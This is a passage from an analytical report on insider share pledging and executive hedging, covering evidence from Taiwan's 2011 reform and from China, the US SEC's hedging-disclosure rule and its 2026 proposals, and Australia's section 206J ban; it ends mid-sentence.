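| Had pledged up to half | 83 | 34% | 31% |
| Had pledged more than half | 44 | 79% | 63% |
| Had pledged more than half and had a strong rival | 22 | 88% | 63% |

Owners with the most to lose cut their pledges the most, although on average they stayed above the limit.

The study then compared 28 affected companies with 54 similar ones, matched by industry, where no insider had pledged shares. In the three days around the final vote, the affected companies' shares returned 1.9 percentage points more than those of the matched companies, and 2.5 points more where the owner had a strong rival. Differences this large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The June debate moved prices very little, as one would expect if investors thought the proposal would fail.

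The researchers also compared average values in the two years before 2011 with those in 2011 and 2012. The Taiwanese market fell by more than 30% around this time, so all the groups lost value. The changes in the table are adjusted for differences in size, debt, ownership and other characteristics.

| Change in Tobin's Q | Affected companies | Matched companies without pledging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
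| All affected companies | −0.29 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| Those with a strong rival | −0.29 | −0.42 | 0.13 |

The difference of 0.13 is 9.6% of the average Tobin's Q in the full sample, and it is the paper's main estimate of what heavy pledging costs shareholders. But the affected companies lost the same amount in both rows. The estimate is larger for companies with a strong rival only because their matches did worse, so the estimate depends heavily on the quality of a small number of matches.

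Companies with heavily pledged owners might also cope better with falling markets for some unrelated reason. To check this, Dou and colleagues replaced the matches with companies whose owners had pledged less than half of their shares, and found similar results. The price reaction on the day of the vote also supports their findings, because the later market fall cannot explain it. Wang and Chou (2018), in *The impact of share pledging regulations on stock trading and firm valuation*, studied three changes in Taiwan's pledging rules and found that companies with pledging directors earned higher returns than others around all three. Institutional investors then bought more of these companies' shares.

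### What the reform can identify

The design identifies the law's effect on heavily pledged companies with a controlling shareholder. That is close to the effect of pledging, but the law reduced pledging by threatening the owners' votes. Investors may have welcomed the possible loss of votes because a controlling shareholder who is harder to outvote can more easily run the company for her own benefit. On 25 October, investors couldn't know which owners would repay their loans and which would keep them and lose votes, so the price rise around that day may reflect hope for less pledging or for weaker control by the owners.

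Dou and colleagues have a partial answer. They found similar changes in Tobin's Q after leaving out companies whose owners did not reduce their pledges and whose control therefore came under threat. Owners who kept around 60% of their shares pledged lost the votes on only about a tenth of their shares, which would rarely cost them control. In companies without a controlling shareholder, managers hardly reduced their pledges, and the law had no visible effect on value. We would expect this if pledging lowers company value, but also if investors mainly cared about weakening controlling owners.

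The reform is also weak evidence about small pledges, because owners went from pledging about four-fifths of their shares to pledging somewhat less than two-thirds. An American executive who has pledged a tenth of her shares is in a very different position.

Across the whole sample, the researchers compared each company with itself over time and found that Tobin's Q was about 0.09 lower, or 6.6% of the average, in years when an insider had pledged shares. They also studied share prices around the announcements that Taiwanese companies must make within five business days of a change in pledging. Prices fell by about 0.5% relative to a benchmark when an insider pledged more, but did not clearly change when an insider pledged less. Investors were probably reacting in part to the news that an insider needed money, because if they had objected only to the pledge itself, prices should have risen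 when pledges were reduced.

### Forced sales in the crash of 2008

Pledging could lower a company's value because investors fear that a large fall in the share price will trigger margin calls, which would push the price down further. Taiwanese banks would lend up to 60% of the value of the shares and usually required collateral worth 120% of the debt. An owner who borrowed the full 60% would get a margin call after the share price fell by 28%. Between June and August 2008, the average Taiwanese share fell by about 30%.

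Insiders who had pledged more than 75% of their shares cut their holdings by about six percentage points more than other insiders in those months. The heavy pledgers may have worked at worse companies, so Dou and colleagues also compared insiders within the same company. The gap then shrank to three points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A finer measure of pledging gave a clearer result. An insider who had pledged all their shares sold about nine points more than a colleague who had pledged none.

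If an insider who owned more than 5% of a company had pledged over three-quarters of her stake and then sold, the company's return over the three months was 19 percentage points lower than at other companies, or 22 points lower than at matched ones. Companies where such an insider had pledged as much but didn't sell did no worse than the rest.

The researchers accept that this link between forced sales and deeper crashes is only a correlation. A large fall in the share price causes margin calls and sales, so the companies where pledged insiders sold probably include many whose shares had already fallen furthest for other reasons. The 19-point figure is therefore likely to overstate the harm from the sales. The result for the whole period from 2003 to 2013 is less dramatic. In the year after a large insider had pledged most of her stake, the company's average loss on its worst 1% of trading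 days was about 0.6 percentage points greater, compared with a usual loss of about 7%.

American evidence around the financial crisis also points to extra risk. It relies on a shock to the supply of loans, which changed how much insiders could borrow for reasons outside their companies. Pledging was associated with an extra rise in risk to shareholders equal to 16.5% of the size of the average yearly change in risk beforehand, although the companies' underlying business had not changed. When insiders stopped pledging, risk fell by 31.1% of that average change.

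### Where the borrowed money goes

A pledge may also help the other shareholders if the owner lends the borrowed money to the company. *Firm financing through insider stock pledges* (Pan and Qian, 2024) argues that this happened in mainland China, where private companies often struggle to get bank loans. The number of pledges there grew 38-fold between 2003 and 2017, when outstanding loans against pledged shares reached 2.9tn yuan, about a quarter of all bank credit to the private sector.

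Pledges meant to finance the listed company rose from 7% of controlling shareholders' pledges in 2003 to 36% in 2017. For every dollar borrowed this way, 87 cents reached the company, mostly as loans from its owner. Share prices rose when investors learned of these pledges, but not when they learned of other pledges. Owners were more likely to help if they held a large stake and the company was short of finance. Pan and Qian suggest that American and Taiwanese studies find harm because companies in those markets need the money less, or because their owners' stakes are too small to make such help worthwhile.

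This is an exception to the Taiwanese result, but a company that borrows from an owner who has pledged her shares takes on a new risk. If its share price falls, she may need her money back to meet a margin call when the company is least able to repay her.

It is also unclear how common such help is. *Share Pledging in China* (He, Liu and Zhu, 2024) examined public disclosures from 2007 to 2019 and found that only 7.8% of pledges financed the listed company. It also reports a 2019 survey by Tsinghua University and China's securities regulator, which almost every company answered. Shareholders could name several uses for the money they raised by pledging. Among the largest shareholders who had pledged, 36.1% said they had used money for the listed company and 67.3% said they had used it elsewhere.

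| Use outside the listed company | Share of pledging largest shareholders |
|---|---|
| Starting or investing in new companies | 33.0% |
| Repaying personal debts | 25.3% |
| Personal consumption | 13.6% |
| Financial investments | 5.2% |

The survey counts people and the 7.8% counts transactions, so both can be right. An owner might pledge shares ten times and use the money to help her listed company only once. But Pan and Qian's 36% for 2017 also counts transactions, and different years are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two teams probably classified the pledges differently. They agree on the larger point, since Pan and Qian found that about 70% of controlling shareholders' transactions over their whole period funded other investments.

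He and colleagues see these other investments as a benefit in themselves. In 2013, China's stock exchanges began handling pledges, and securities firms became the main lenders. These firms cared mostly about the value of the shares, whereas the state-owned banks had discriminated against private borrowers. After the change, private shareholders added companies to their portfolios much faster than state-owned shareholders did. The extra increase was 128% of the national average, and nearly all of it came from newly founded companies.

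New companies may be good for the Chinese economy, but the listed company's outside shareholders don't own them. Those shareholders bear the risk of a forced sale, while the owner keeps the profit from her new venture. The findings of He and colleagues are compatible with those from Taiwan because the two papers measure gains and losses to different people. The positive price reactions that Pan and Qian found do contradict a general claim that pledging harms shareholders, but only for the minority of pledges that finance the listed company.

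China tightened its rules on pledging in 2018. Su and Alexiou (2023), in *Impact of share pledging by controlling shareholders on firm value*, find that the companies' crash risk then fell and that controlling shareholders diverted less from them. Owners also put more of the money from pledges into their listed companies. So a limit on pledging doesn't have to stop the pledges that help a company.

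### Too careful, or too attentive to the share price

A pledge can change which projects an owner wants her company to take on. Suppose she has borrowed $60m against all her shares, which are worth $100m, on the usual Taiwanese terms. The company could start a project with an even chance of raising the share price by 40% or lowering it by 30%. On average it would add $5m to the value of her shares, and diversified shareholders would want it. But a 30% fall would reduce her shares to $70m, below the $72m at which the bank can make a margin call. If the bank then forced a sale and she lost control of the company, which she valued at $15m, her expected loss of $7.5m would outweigh the expected gain of $5m, so she would turn the project down.

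Dou and colleagues find some signs of such caution. When a controlling shareholder had pledged more than 75% of her shares, her company's capital spending was lower by 1.4% of its assets. The difference is large, since the average company in the sample spent 3.0%, but it would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The company also spent slightly less on research and development and operated in almost 10% more industries, which spreads its risk.

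The reform cannot confirm these results, because investment plans change too slowly to show a response within two years. An owner who needs cash may also run a company that can't afford to invest. The evidence for excessive caution is therefore weaker than the evidence that heavy pledging lowers a company's value.

An owner who is close to a margin call can also try to prop up the share price. Suppose a company has 10m shares worth $10 each, and its controlling shareholder owns 3m of them. She has the company buy 1m shares from the public at $12, which is $2m more than they are worth. Each of the remaining 9m shares loses about 22 cents. She loses $0.67m, and the other shareholders who kept their shares lose $1.33m, although only she was at risk of a margin call.

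In *Share Pledges and Margin Call Pressure*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied share buybacks of this kind in Taiwan. They found that controlling shareholders used buybacks to fend off margin calls and keep control. Investors seemed to notice, since they discounted the benefits of the programmes. Pledging had no reliable link to buybacks where control was not at stake. They also found that the limit on votes made companies much less likely to buy back shares, which supports the view that the loans had been driving the buybacks.

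Executives can also make a company's financial accounts look better for the same purpose. Dou and colleagues cite an investigation into WorldCom, the American telephone company that collapsed in 2002. The investigation identified the chief executive's wish to protect his pledged shares as a major cause of the fraud.

The interest that companies pay on their own debt is another test of how pledging affects an owner's behaviour. A company's lenders gain little from a successful gamble and lose money from a failed one, so they should charge less if the owner is cautious and more if she gambles or hides bad news. Puleo, McDonald and Kozlowski (2021) find in *Share-pledging and the cost of debt* that companies whose executives pledge pay lower interest relative to a benchmark, and they attribute this to the executives' greater caution.

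Shen and Zhang, in *Share Pledging of Insiders and Corporate Debt Contracting*, reach the opposite conclusion from the Taiwanese reform. Companies whose directors had to cut heavy pledges could afterwards borrow more cheaply than matched companies, for longer, in larger amounts and with less collateral. Small pledges made little difference. Loans became clearly more expensive once insiders had pledged more than about 6% of the company's shares, or once the chief executive or chair alone had pledged more than about 2.5%. (Ellison's pledges at Oracle are well above both levels.)

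Shen and Zhang think that pledging encourages risky investment, because an insider keeps the gains and bears only part of the losses. That fits a loan without recourse, or a borrower with no other assets, but Dou and colleagues report that Taiwanese loans usually have recourse. According to the abstract of *Share pledging of insiders and corporate debt contracting* (2025), pledging goes with more manipulation of earnings as well as more risk-taking. The manipulation explains the higher interest more easily than the risk-taking does, since a bank has reason to worry about an owner who hides bad news even if she avoids risky projects.

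The two studies of the reform also differ on where pledging matters most. Shen and Zhang find a larger effect on borrowing costs in companies without a controlling shareholder, while Dou and colleagues find that the law changed little in such companies. It is therefore still unclear whether heavily pledged owners take too little risk or too much, and this may depend on how much they own besides the shares.

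There is better evidence that pledging makes owners pay attention to the current share price, which is almost the opposite of the indifference that a hedge encourages. Near a margin call, an owner may care more about this month's price than about the company's value in five years. Recourse doesn't remove this pressure. Most loans in Taiwan had recourse, and outside shareholders there still seem to have gained when owners had to reduce their pledges.

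## The American rule that companies disclose their hedging policies

In 2010, the United States Congress required companies to disclose whether they allowed hedging. This was milder than Taiwan's approach to pledging, which took votes away from directors who had pledged too many shares. The American requirement is in Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Senate banking committee, as quoted by the SEC, said shareholders should know whether executives may use financial instruments to "effectively avoid compensation restrictions that they hold stock long-term", and so collect their pay even if the company does badly.

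The SEC took more than eight years to finish the rule. It proposed a version in February 2015, heard from 22 commenters, and rewrote part of it. The SEC (2018) announced the final version on 18 December 2018. The rule is Item 407(i) of Regulation S-K, which lists much of what American companies must disclose. Larger companies had to comply in fiscal years that began on or after 1 July 2019, and smaller and recently listed ones a year later.

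Shareholders already had some information about hedging. Since 2006, larger companies have published a Compensation Discussion and Analysis (CD&A), which explains how and why they pay their "named executive officers". These are usually the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives. The SEC's rules for the CD&A list a company's hedging policy as an example of what to cover, if material. Directors and senior officers must also report their own hedges on Form 4.

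But Form 4 does not reveal the company's policy, as the SEC pointed out. If an executive reports a collar, her company may have no policy, it may allow that kind of hedge, or she may have broken its rules. If nobody reports a hedge, the company may forbid hedging, its insiders may not have wanted to hedge, or one of them may have hedged and failed to report it. If the company has published a ban, a reported collar is probably a breach, and a lack of reports means that insiders either obeyed or hid their hedges.

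### What a company has to disclose

A company must describe any practice or policy, written or not, on whether its employees and directors may make transactions that offset a fall in the market value of its shares. The rule lists prepaid variable forwards, equity swaps, collars and exchange funds, and also covers any other transaction with the same effect. It applies to shares granted as pay, whether vested or unvested, and to shares held for any other reason.

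The rule covers policies for directors, all employees, including officers, and anyone they designate to act for them. Several commenters wanted to limit it to directors and executives, arguing that a junior employee can't move the share price. The SEC kept the wider group because Congress wrote "any employee". It added that some employees below executive rank, such as key research scientists, may own a lot of stock and affect the company's value. It left companies to decide who counts as a designee.

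The rule covers shares in the company itself, its parent, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Final Hedging Disclosure Rules* (2019) explains that a company may pay people in shares of an affiliate, such as a separately listed subsidiary, to give them the same kind of incentive as its own shares would.

The company can print its policy in full or give a fair and accurate summary. Either way, it must identify any kinds of hedging that it specifically allows or forbids. A company without a policy must say so, or say that it generally permits hedging. The disclosure goes in the proxy statement for the election of directors, so shareholders can read it before they vote. Foreign companies that are exempt from the American proxy rules don't have to provide it.

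The 2015 proposal would have required companies to disclose which kinds of hedge they prohibited, which they permitted, and which groups of people could use the permitted ones. Commenters objected that companies seldom give formal permission to hedge, and that a list of everything permitted could be long and misleading. The final rule requires companies to disclose only their policy. A company that forbids its executives and directors to hedge can describe that ban without adding that it has no policy for its other employees, so readers have to infer this from the omission.

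Item 407(i) does not prohibit any hedging, and the SEC warned against reading it as a suggestion that companies should have a hedging policy. Companies also do not have to list individual hedges in their proxy statements. Some commenters had asked for this, but the SEC answered that Form 4 already covered officers and directors, and that collecting the information from other employees would be expensive. There is therefore usually no public record when an engineer hedges a large award, whatever her employer's policy says.

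### What counts as a hedge

The SEC deliberately left the word "hedge" undefined. A committee of the American Bar Association had argued that any definition would encourage people to design contracts that fell just outside it. Other commenters wanted a definition, partly because they feared that ordinary diversification would count as hedging. For example, an oil executive might buy airline shares, which might rise when oil shares fell. The SEC decided that a company must describe diversification or trades in a broad index only if its own policy addresses them.

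Two companies can therefore both report a ban on hedging even if only one stops its executives from betting against an industry index. The difference may matter if the index closely follows the company's share price. A company with a strict ban may also let an executive offset a new grant by selling other shares she is free to sell. This reduces her exposure, but few people would call it hedging.

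Pledging mostly falls under Item 403(b), the older rule on disclosing pledged shares. But the SEC gives a non-recourse pledge as an example of a transaction that can hedge the risk of owning shares. A ban on all hedging should therefore rule out non-recourse loans against shares, even at a company that allows other pledges. Shareholders can't check this, because companies don't have to disclose whether a lender has recourse.

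The rule is also limited to price exposure, because it refers only to a decrease in the market value of shares. An executive who forfeits an award loses her claim to the shares even if their market value has not changed. A company could ban every transaction that Item 407(i) describes without clearly banning a contract that paid her $5m if the board cancelled her award. Congress probably never considered such a contract, since every instrument it named pays out according to share prices.

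### How common bans were

The SEC read proxy statements from 2017 for four random samples of 100 companies each to see what companies already disclosed. The table shows the share of companies that disclosed a hedging policy covering each group of people.

| Companies | Named executive officers | Directors | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large) | 97% | 77% | 51% |
| S&P SmallCap 600 (smaller, but listed on an exchange) | 71% | 60% | 33% |
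| Emerging growth companies (mostly recently listed) | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 7% | 6% | 1% |

All or almost all of these policies prohibited or restricted hedging. With samples of this size, chance could move the figures near the middle of the range by nine or ten points either way, far less than the gap between large and small companies.

The groups in the two bottom rows make up about 44% of the 5,795 companies that the rule covers. If the samples are representative, only about 9% of the companies in these groups disclosed a hedging policy for their top executives. But these companies didn't have to publish a CD&A, so some may have banned hedging without disclosing it.

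Other counts trace the change at large companies. The figure for 2009 comes from the poll on TheCorporateCounsel.net, and the SEC reports the rest.

| Year | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 90 companies in an online poll | 37% prohibited hedges such as collars |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 67% disclosed a policy for top executives |
| 2014 | 100 of the Fortune 500 | 95% disclosed a policy, nearly always a ban |
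| 2015 | 250 largest in the S&P 500 | 92% prohibited hedging by executives |
| 2017 | 100 of the S&P 500 | 97% disclosed a policy for top executives |
| 2018 | 100 largest on the two main exchanges | 93% prohibited hedging |

These counts aren't strictly comparable, because some include any policy while others include only bans, and they cover different companies. The 2009 poll is the weakest, since its respondents chose to take part. But the increase is too large to result from differences between the samples. It also appears among smaller listed companies, where the share with a disclosed policy for top executives rose from 29% in 2012 to 71% in 2017.

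The Council of Institutional Investors told the regulator that 84% of S&P 500 companies prohibited employees from hedging, which seems to contradict the 51% in the first table. The council probably also counted companies that banned only executives from hedging, since executives are employees too.

### Whether disclosure changed anything

Nearly all of the largest companies had adopted a hedging policy before Item 407(i) took effect in 2019, so the rule mostly made them disclose policies they already had. The Dodd-Frank Act may still have encouraged them to adopt those policies. Companies knew from 2010 that they would have to disclose their position, and a board that would be embarrassed to say it allowed hedging could ban it first. The SEC thinks this and demand from shareholders may explain part of the increase in policies, but says it cannot be certain of the causes.

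Boards faced other pressures to ban hedging in the same years. The Act also gave shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay, which made boards more anxious to avoid criticism. Haynes Boone's *New SEC Rules Regarding Disclosure of Hedging Policies Are Now Effective* notes that both large proxy advisers objected to hedging by insiders, and that Glass Lewis favoured strict bans. A board could also satisfy these critics easily. In 2000, the year with the most recorded hedges by insiders, only about 2% of listed companies had an insider who reported one, so most boards were forbidding something that none of their executives did.

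If the rule itself changed behaviour, the effect should be clearest among small companies, which were the least likely to have a hedging policy and had no earlier duty to disclose one. But the SEC's samples stop in 2017, and there seems to be no comparable count for 2024 to 2026.

A new count alone might not show whether the rule led companies to adopt policies. If the share of small companies disclosing a policy rose from 7% in 2017 to 60% now, for example, some of the new disclosers might have had a ban all along and mentioned it only when the rule made them. Researchers would need to know when each company adopted its policy. They could also check whether insiders' hedges on Form 4 became rarer at companies that introduced a ban, which would be better evidence about behaviour than any count of policies. The extra year that small companies had before they had to disclose would help.

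### The proposals of May and November 2026

In 2026 the SEC proposed two sets of changes to what companies disclose about pay. The first came on 19 May, according to WorldatWork (2026), an association for pay professionals. It would create a category of companies with lighter disclosure duties, made up of those whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2bn (Kesner and Weinstein, 2026, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*). About 81% of all public companies would fall into this category, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster (2026).

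These companies would report the pay of three named executive officers instead of five and would no longer have to publish a CD&A or hold advisory votes on pay. But they would probably still have to disclose their hedging policies. Compensation Advisory Partners' *SEC Proposes Significant Reduction in Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) says their treatment would closely resemble that of emerging growth companies today, which are already subject to Item 407(i). They could also drop some other Item 407 disclosures, and Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* (2026) lists the compensation committee's report among them.

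The November proposal would change the rules on pay for larger companies too. The SEC sent it to the White House for review on 26 August, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026), and published it on 13 November (SEC, 2026). Most companies would have only two named executive officers, the chief executive and the finance chief. The proposal would require the CD&A to address three topics and would remove the current list of 15 example topics.

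Hedging policy is on that list as example (xiii) in the current rules, which also covers the minimum shareholdings that companies require of their executives. (National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026) counts twelve examples, but the list has at least thirteen.) A company could still discuss either subject in its CD&A, and might have to if it were a material part of how it pays people, but the rules would no longer prompt it to.

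For hedging, the loss would be small as long as Item 407(i) remains. The SEC's announcement describes changes to Item 402, the section on executive pay, and mentions neither hedging nor Item 407(i). Companies would therefore probably still have to disclose their hedging policies, unless the 542-page proposal contains an amendment that the announcement omits. The duty is also required by statute, so only Congress can repeal it, though the SEC can exempt some kinds of company, as it did with listed closed-end funds in 2018.

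The loss of information could be greater for minimum shareholding requirements, because Item 407(i) doesn't cover them. These requirements can stop an executive from selling unrestricted shares to offset a new grant, which a hedging ban normally can't. If companies stopped describing them, shareholders would find it harder to tell whether executives could undo their awards through ordinary sales.

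Shareholders might also learn less about pledges. Under Item 403(b), companies list pledges individually only for directors, nominees and named executive officers, and include other executives' pledges in a group total. If a company's chief lawyer is its fourth-best-paid executive and has pledged 1m shares, her pledge now appears beside her name. With only two named executive officers, it would be included only in the group total, unless she was also a director or the SEC changed Item 403(b) to keep her listed. She would still have to report hedges on Form 4, but not pledges. Larry Ellison's pledges at Oracle would still be listed individually because he is a director.

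One of the new tables would follow each equity award from grant to vesting, exercise or expiry. This could make executives' incentives easier to see by helping outsiders work out how much an executive could still forfeit, but the table would not show whether she had hedged the award.

Neither proposal has changed the rules yet. Comments on the May proposal closed on 20 July, and Davis Polk thought a final rule might come in late 2026 or early 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins still called his other changes "previously proposed actions" when the agency announced the November proposal. Comments on the November proposal are open until 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so they cannot close before January 2027. Meridian's *SEC Publishes Updated Regulatory Agenda* (2026) estimated in July, when the SEC still hoped to publish its pay proposal by October, that final rules would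 apply to proxy statements from mid-2027 at the earliest.

### Disclosure or a ban

Supporters of disclosure alone can argue that a single legal rule on hedging would suit some companies badly. A partial hedge can make an executive with most of her wealth in the company more willing to take good risks. The SEC says the net effect depends on the company's opportunities and on the kind and amount of hedging. If the company forbids the hedge, the executive may sell shares instead, which gives up any later gain on them along with the risk of loss.

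Two commenters worried that the disclosure rule would push small companies' boards to adopt a ban they didn't need, just to avoid reporting that they had no policy. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened, but the same pressure may have spread bans among large companies, where most investors welcomed them.

Disclosure also takes each company little time and money, so the rule can be worthwhile even if it improves few decisions. The regulator estimated that an average filing would take two hours of work in the first year and one hour a year afterwards. Over the first three years, companies would together spend about 5,300 hours of their own time a year and about $700,000 on outside professionals.

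The rule's main weakness is that disclosure works only if shareholders can punish a board whose policy they dislike. They can vote against its directors, but at a company with a dominant owner they may lose, as Oracle's other shareholders did in the 2026 vote on executive pay. Bettis and colleagues found that companies with hedging insiders had fewer independent directors, so the boards most willing to allow hedging may also be the least responsive to criticism.

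Shareholders also learn little about enforcement from a published ban. The company decides what its policy covers, whether anyone has broken it and what the penalty is. Item 407(i) doesn't require the company to disclose breaches. A shareholder who finds a forbidden collar reported on Form 4 may never learn whether the board responded, and has no similar way to check on employees who don't file the form.

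These weaknesses matter more when an executive hedges unvested shares. The case for letting boards decide is fairly strong for vested shares, because she could usually sell them anyway and a collar at least keeps some of her exposure. It is much weaker for unvested shares, because a hedge defeats the purpose of the award. American law could therefore forbid hedging of unvested awards and leave the rest to disclosure, much as Australia and some European rules single out unvested pay. The ban would mainly affect smaller companies that have no policy, since nearly all of the largest already prohibit hedging. An executive who owned vested shares could still get around it by hedging those instead.

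## Australian and European bans on hedging unvested pay

From 2007, Australia required companies to publish their policy on hedging by directors and executives and explain how they enforced it. In *Corporations Amendment (Improving Accountability on Director and Executive Remuneration) Bill 2011* (2011), the notes to a draft law, Australian Treasury officials objected that this requirement told shareholders about hedging but left it legal. A ban took effect on 1 July 2011.

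### Why Australia went further than disclosure

Before the ban, executives in Australia could easily buy hedges. *Remuneration Disclosure Changes*, a note from that period by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, says that investment banks sold executives various ways to hedge their options, some of which let them keep part of any further gain. Only a small proportion of listed companies had an explicit policy against hedging, although more boards were adopting one.

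The Australian ban came out of an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. In *Executive remuneration* (2010), the Commission preferred to leave pay to boards and make them more accountable. It rejected a cap on pay and a binding shareholder vote as impractical and costly. It also found that executive pay at the largest companies rose by about 6% a year in real terms from 2000 to 2007 and then fell by around 16% a year, largely because companies had tied more of it to performance. A hedging ban suits this approach because tying pay to performance achieves little if executives can privately hedge against a fall in their pay.

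The Productivity Commission's September 2009 draft proposed barring all company executives from hedging unvested shares, according to Bright Law's *Productivity Commission Draft Report on Executive Remuneration*. The final recommendation, as the Australian Treasury lists it, covers only "key management personnel", the people with authority to plan, direct and control the company's activities, including all its directors.

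The Treasury gave two reasons for the ban. Hedging cuts the link between pay and the company's performance, and it creates a conflict of interest because the executive may gain when the share price falls. The first reason is stronger. The executive in the earlier example, who has a collar on 100,000 shares, still ends up richer if the share price is $90 than if it is $20. She profits from a fall only if she has hedged more shares than she holds, or if she forfeits the award while the hedge is open.

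### Whom section 206J binds, and what it forbids

The ban is section 206J of the Corporations Act, which the Parliament of Australia's *Corporations Amendment (Improving Accountability on Director and Executive Remuneration) Act 2011* (2011) inserted. It applies to key management personnel of companies with public disclosure duties, which in practice are mainly listed companies. They may not enter into an arrangement, with anyone, that would limit their exposure to risk "relating to an element of the member's remuneration" that

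- has not vested, or
- has vested but is still under a holding lock, which is a restriction on selling.

Pay due on a later date counts as unvested until then, so the section covers deferred cash bonuses as well as shares.

The Treasury's draft would have banned hedging only for pay that depended on a performance condition. An executive who merely had to stay for three years to receive her shares could arguably have hedged them. She could also have hedged a bonus once she had met the target, even if the company was still holding the money back. The final text bans hedging in both cases.

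The word "risk" also makes the section broader than the US SEC's disclosure rule, which refers only to a fall in the market value of shares. An executive whose board might cancel her award faces a risk relating to her pay, whatever the share price does. On its ordinary meaning, section 206J therefore forbids her to protect herself against forfeiture as well as against a fall in price. The section bars such arrangements "with anyone", so she apparently cannot make one with her own employer either, such as a promise of cash if her shares lapse.

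The ban extends to relatives, because an executive could otherwise have her husband buy the puts. It covers

- her spouse and children, and her spouse's children
- dependants of either of them
- any other family member who could be expected to influence her dealings with the company, or be influenced by her in them
- any company she controls.

Friends are not on the list, but if a friend bought the puts and promised to pass the executive the profit, that promise would itself be an arrangement that limited her risk.

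The section forbids key management personnel to "enter into" a hedge but does not expressly forbid them to keep one they already have. Read literally, it would let a manager hedge a three-year award in the month before her promotion to finance chief and keep the hedge afterwards.

### What counts as limiting exposure

The Australian Government's *Corporations Amendment Regulations 2011 (No. 2)* (2011) settle some cases in advance.

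| Treated as a hedge | Not treated as a hedge |
|---|---|
| A put option on incentive pay | Income insurance against death, incapacity or illness |
| A short position in shares that form part of incentive pay | An arrangement that covers foreign currency risk |
| Income insurance against an event that affects the value of the pay or shares | |

The exceptions make sense because they don't weaken an executive's incentive to manage carefully. She has little control over exchange rates and is unlikely to make herself ill to collect on a policy. Insurance that pays when the company misses a profit target can weaken that incentive, because her own work affects whether it pays. Insurance against dismissal appears in neither column. If an executive who lost her job would also lose her unvested shares, such a policy might well break the general rule.

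While the Treasury was consulting on the list, the consultancy Guerdon Associates said in *What is an executive remuneration hedge, and when is it illegal?* that it would be simpler to rely on the principle in section 206J alone. A list gives executives more certainty, but it also shows them which contracts to avoid and which substitutes to ask for. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can exempt a particular arrangement if applying the ban would be unreasonable.

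The regulations define a short position as an obligation to deliver more shares than the person has. An executive with 100,000 vested shares and 100,000 unvested ones could sell 100,000 borrowed shares without being short under this definition, even though the sale would halve her exposure to the share price.

A court might still find that the sale limited the risk on her unvested award, since a gain on one block of shares offsets a loss on the other. But by that reasoning, simply selling her free shares would also break the law, and Parliament is very unlikely to have meant that. The more natural reading is that she may hedge any shares she could sell. The ban is then less effective the more free shares an executive owns.

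### A fine of about one day's pay

An executive who hedges commits an offence of strict liability, so a prosecutor need not prove that she meant to escape her incentives. If a relative makes the hedge, the executive is guilty only if she was reckless about it, and the relative is guilty only if the breach was intentional. The maximum penalty for each offence is 60 penalty units, the figure given in the March 2023 text of the Parliament of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (2023). The government adjusts the value of a unit from time to time. ASIC has put 5,000 units at A$1.65m, which makes 60 units worth A$19,800.

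According to the Productivity Commission, the chief executives of Australia's 20 largest companies earned an average of A$7.2m in 2008–09, so the fine is about one day of that pay. The same Act sets much harsher penalties for other misconduct. Insider trading carries up to 15 years in prison, and an executive who votes on executive pay as another shareholder's proxy, without instructions on how to vote, can get five years.

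Suppose an Australian executive holds the 100,000 unvested shares from the earlier example, priced at A$50 each, and reducing her risk with a collar is worth A$250,000 to her. She would buy the collar even if she were certain to pay the fine. But her employer could also add a term to the award that makes her forfeit the shares if she hedges. She would then risk losing A$5.0m, and the collar would not be worth buying if the chance of discovery were above about 5%.

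This threat weakens when the share price falls. At A$20, the award is worth A$2.0m and the collar has paid her A$2.5m. If the company discovers the hedge and cancels the award, she has about A$2.48m after the fine, while a colleague with the same award who did not hedge has A$2.0m. To deter her, the contract would have to let the company take the profit on the hedge as well. For some other breaches, the Corporations Act already lets a court fine an individual up to three times what she gained, and a similar maximum here would make the hedge not worth the risk at any share price.

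### What bankers have to promise

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, wrote its own rule in September 2009. Its standards, FSB (2009), are meant to stop banks from rewarding the kind of risk-taking that contributed to the financial crisis. They suggest that banks defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives and other risk-takers, and more for those at the top, over at least three years. More than half of a bonus should be in shares or something similar. If the bank or the banker's business line loses money in the meantime, the bank should cancel deferred pay that has not yet vested. (The standards call this clawback, though it is malus in the terms used here.)

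Under Standard 14, banks should demand that their employees commit not to undermine these arrangements with "personal hedging strategies or compensation- and liability-related insurance". Banks should set up checks "where necessary".

The mention of insurance matters because a banker's deferred pay is partly cash. Suppose a bank defers $600,000 of a bonus and pays it in three yearly instalments, each with $120,000 in shares and $80,000 in cash. After the first payment, the bank makes a large loss and cancels the other two. The banker loses $160,000 in cash, an amount that didn't depend on the share price. A put on the bank's shares might pay out at the same time, but only an insurance policy against cancellation would reliably replace the cash.

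The Financial Stability Board cannot bind banks itself, so countries had to turn its standards into law. The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires bank staff to give almost the same undertaking. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on the directive count a contract as a hedge if another party pays the employee amounts linked to the cut in her bonus. They also count derivatives meant to cover losses on shares she received as pay, but generally allow ordinary insurance for health costs or mortgage payments. Britain kept the undertaking in its own rules after it left the EU. In October 2025 its regulators shortened the deferral of senior bankers' bonuses to four years, which leaves these bankers with less unvested pay to hedge at any one time.

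An executive who breaks the Australian ban can be convicted of a crime, whereas the European bank rules rely on the employer to enforce them. A bank can learn more about its staff than a prosecutor can, and it can cancel a bonus without going to court. But it may not search very hard for hedges, because a hedge costs the bank nothing when the trader buys it, and the bank could lose a profitable trader by searching.

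### Insurance against malus and clawback

A collar leaves an executive's forfeiture exposure untouched, and insurance against malus does the opposite. Take a policy that pays the market value of any shares the company cancels. With S for the final price and v equal to 1 if the shares vest and 0 if she forfeits them, she receives

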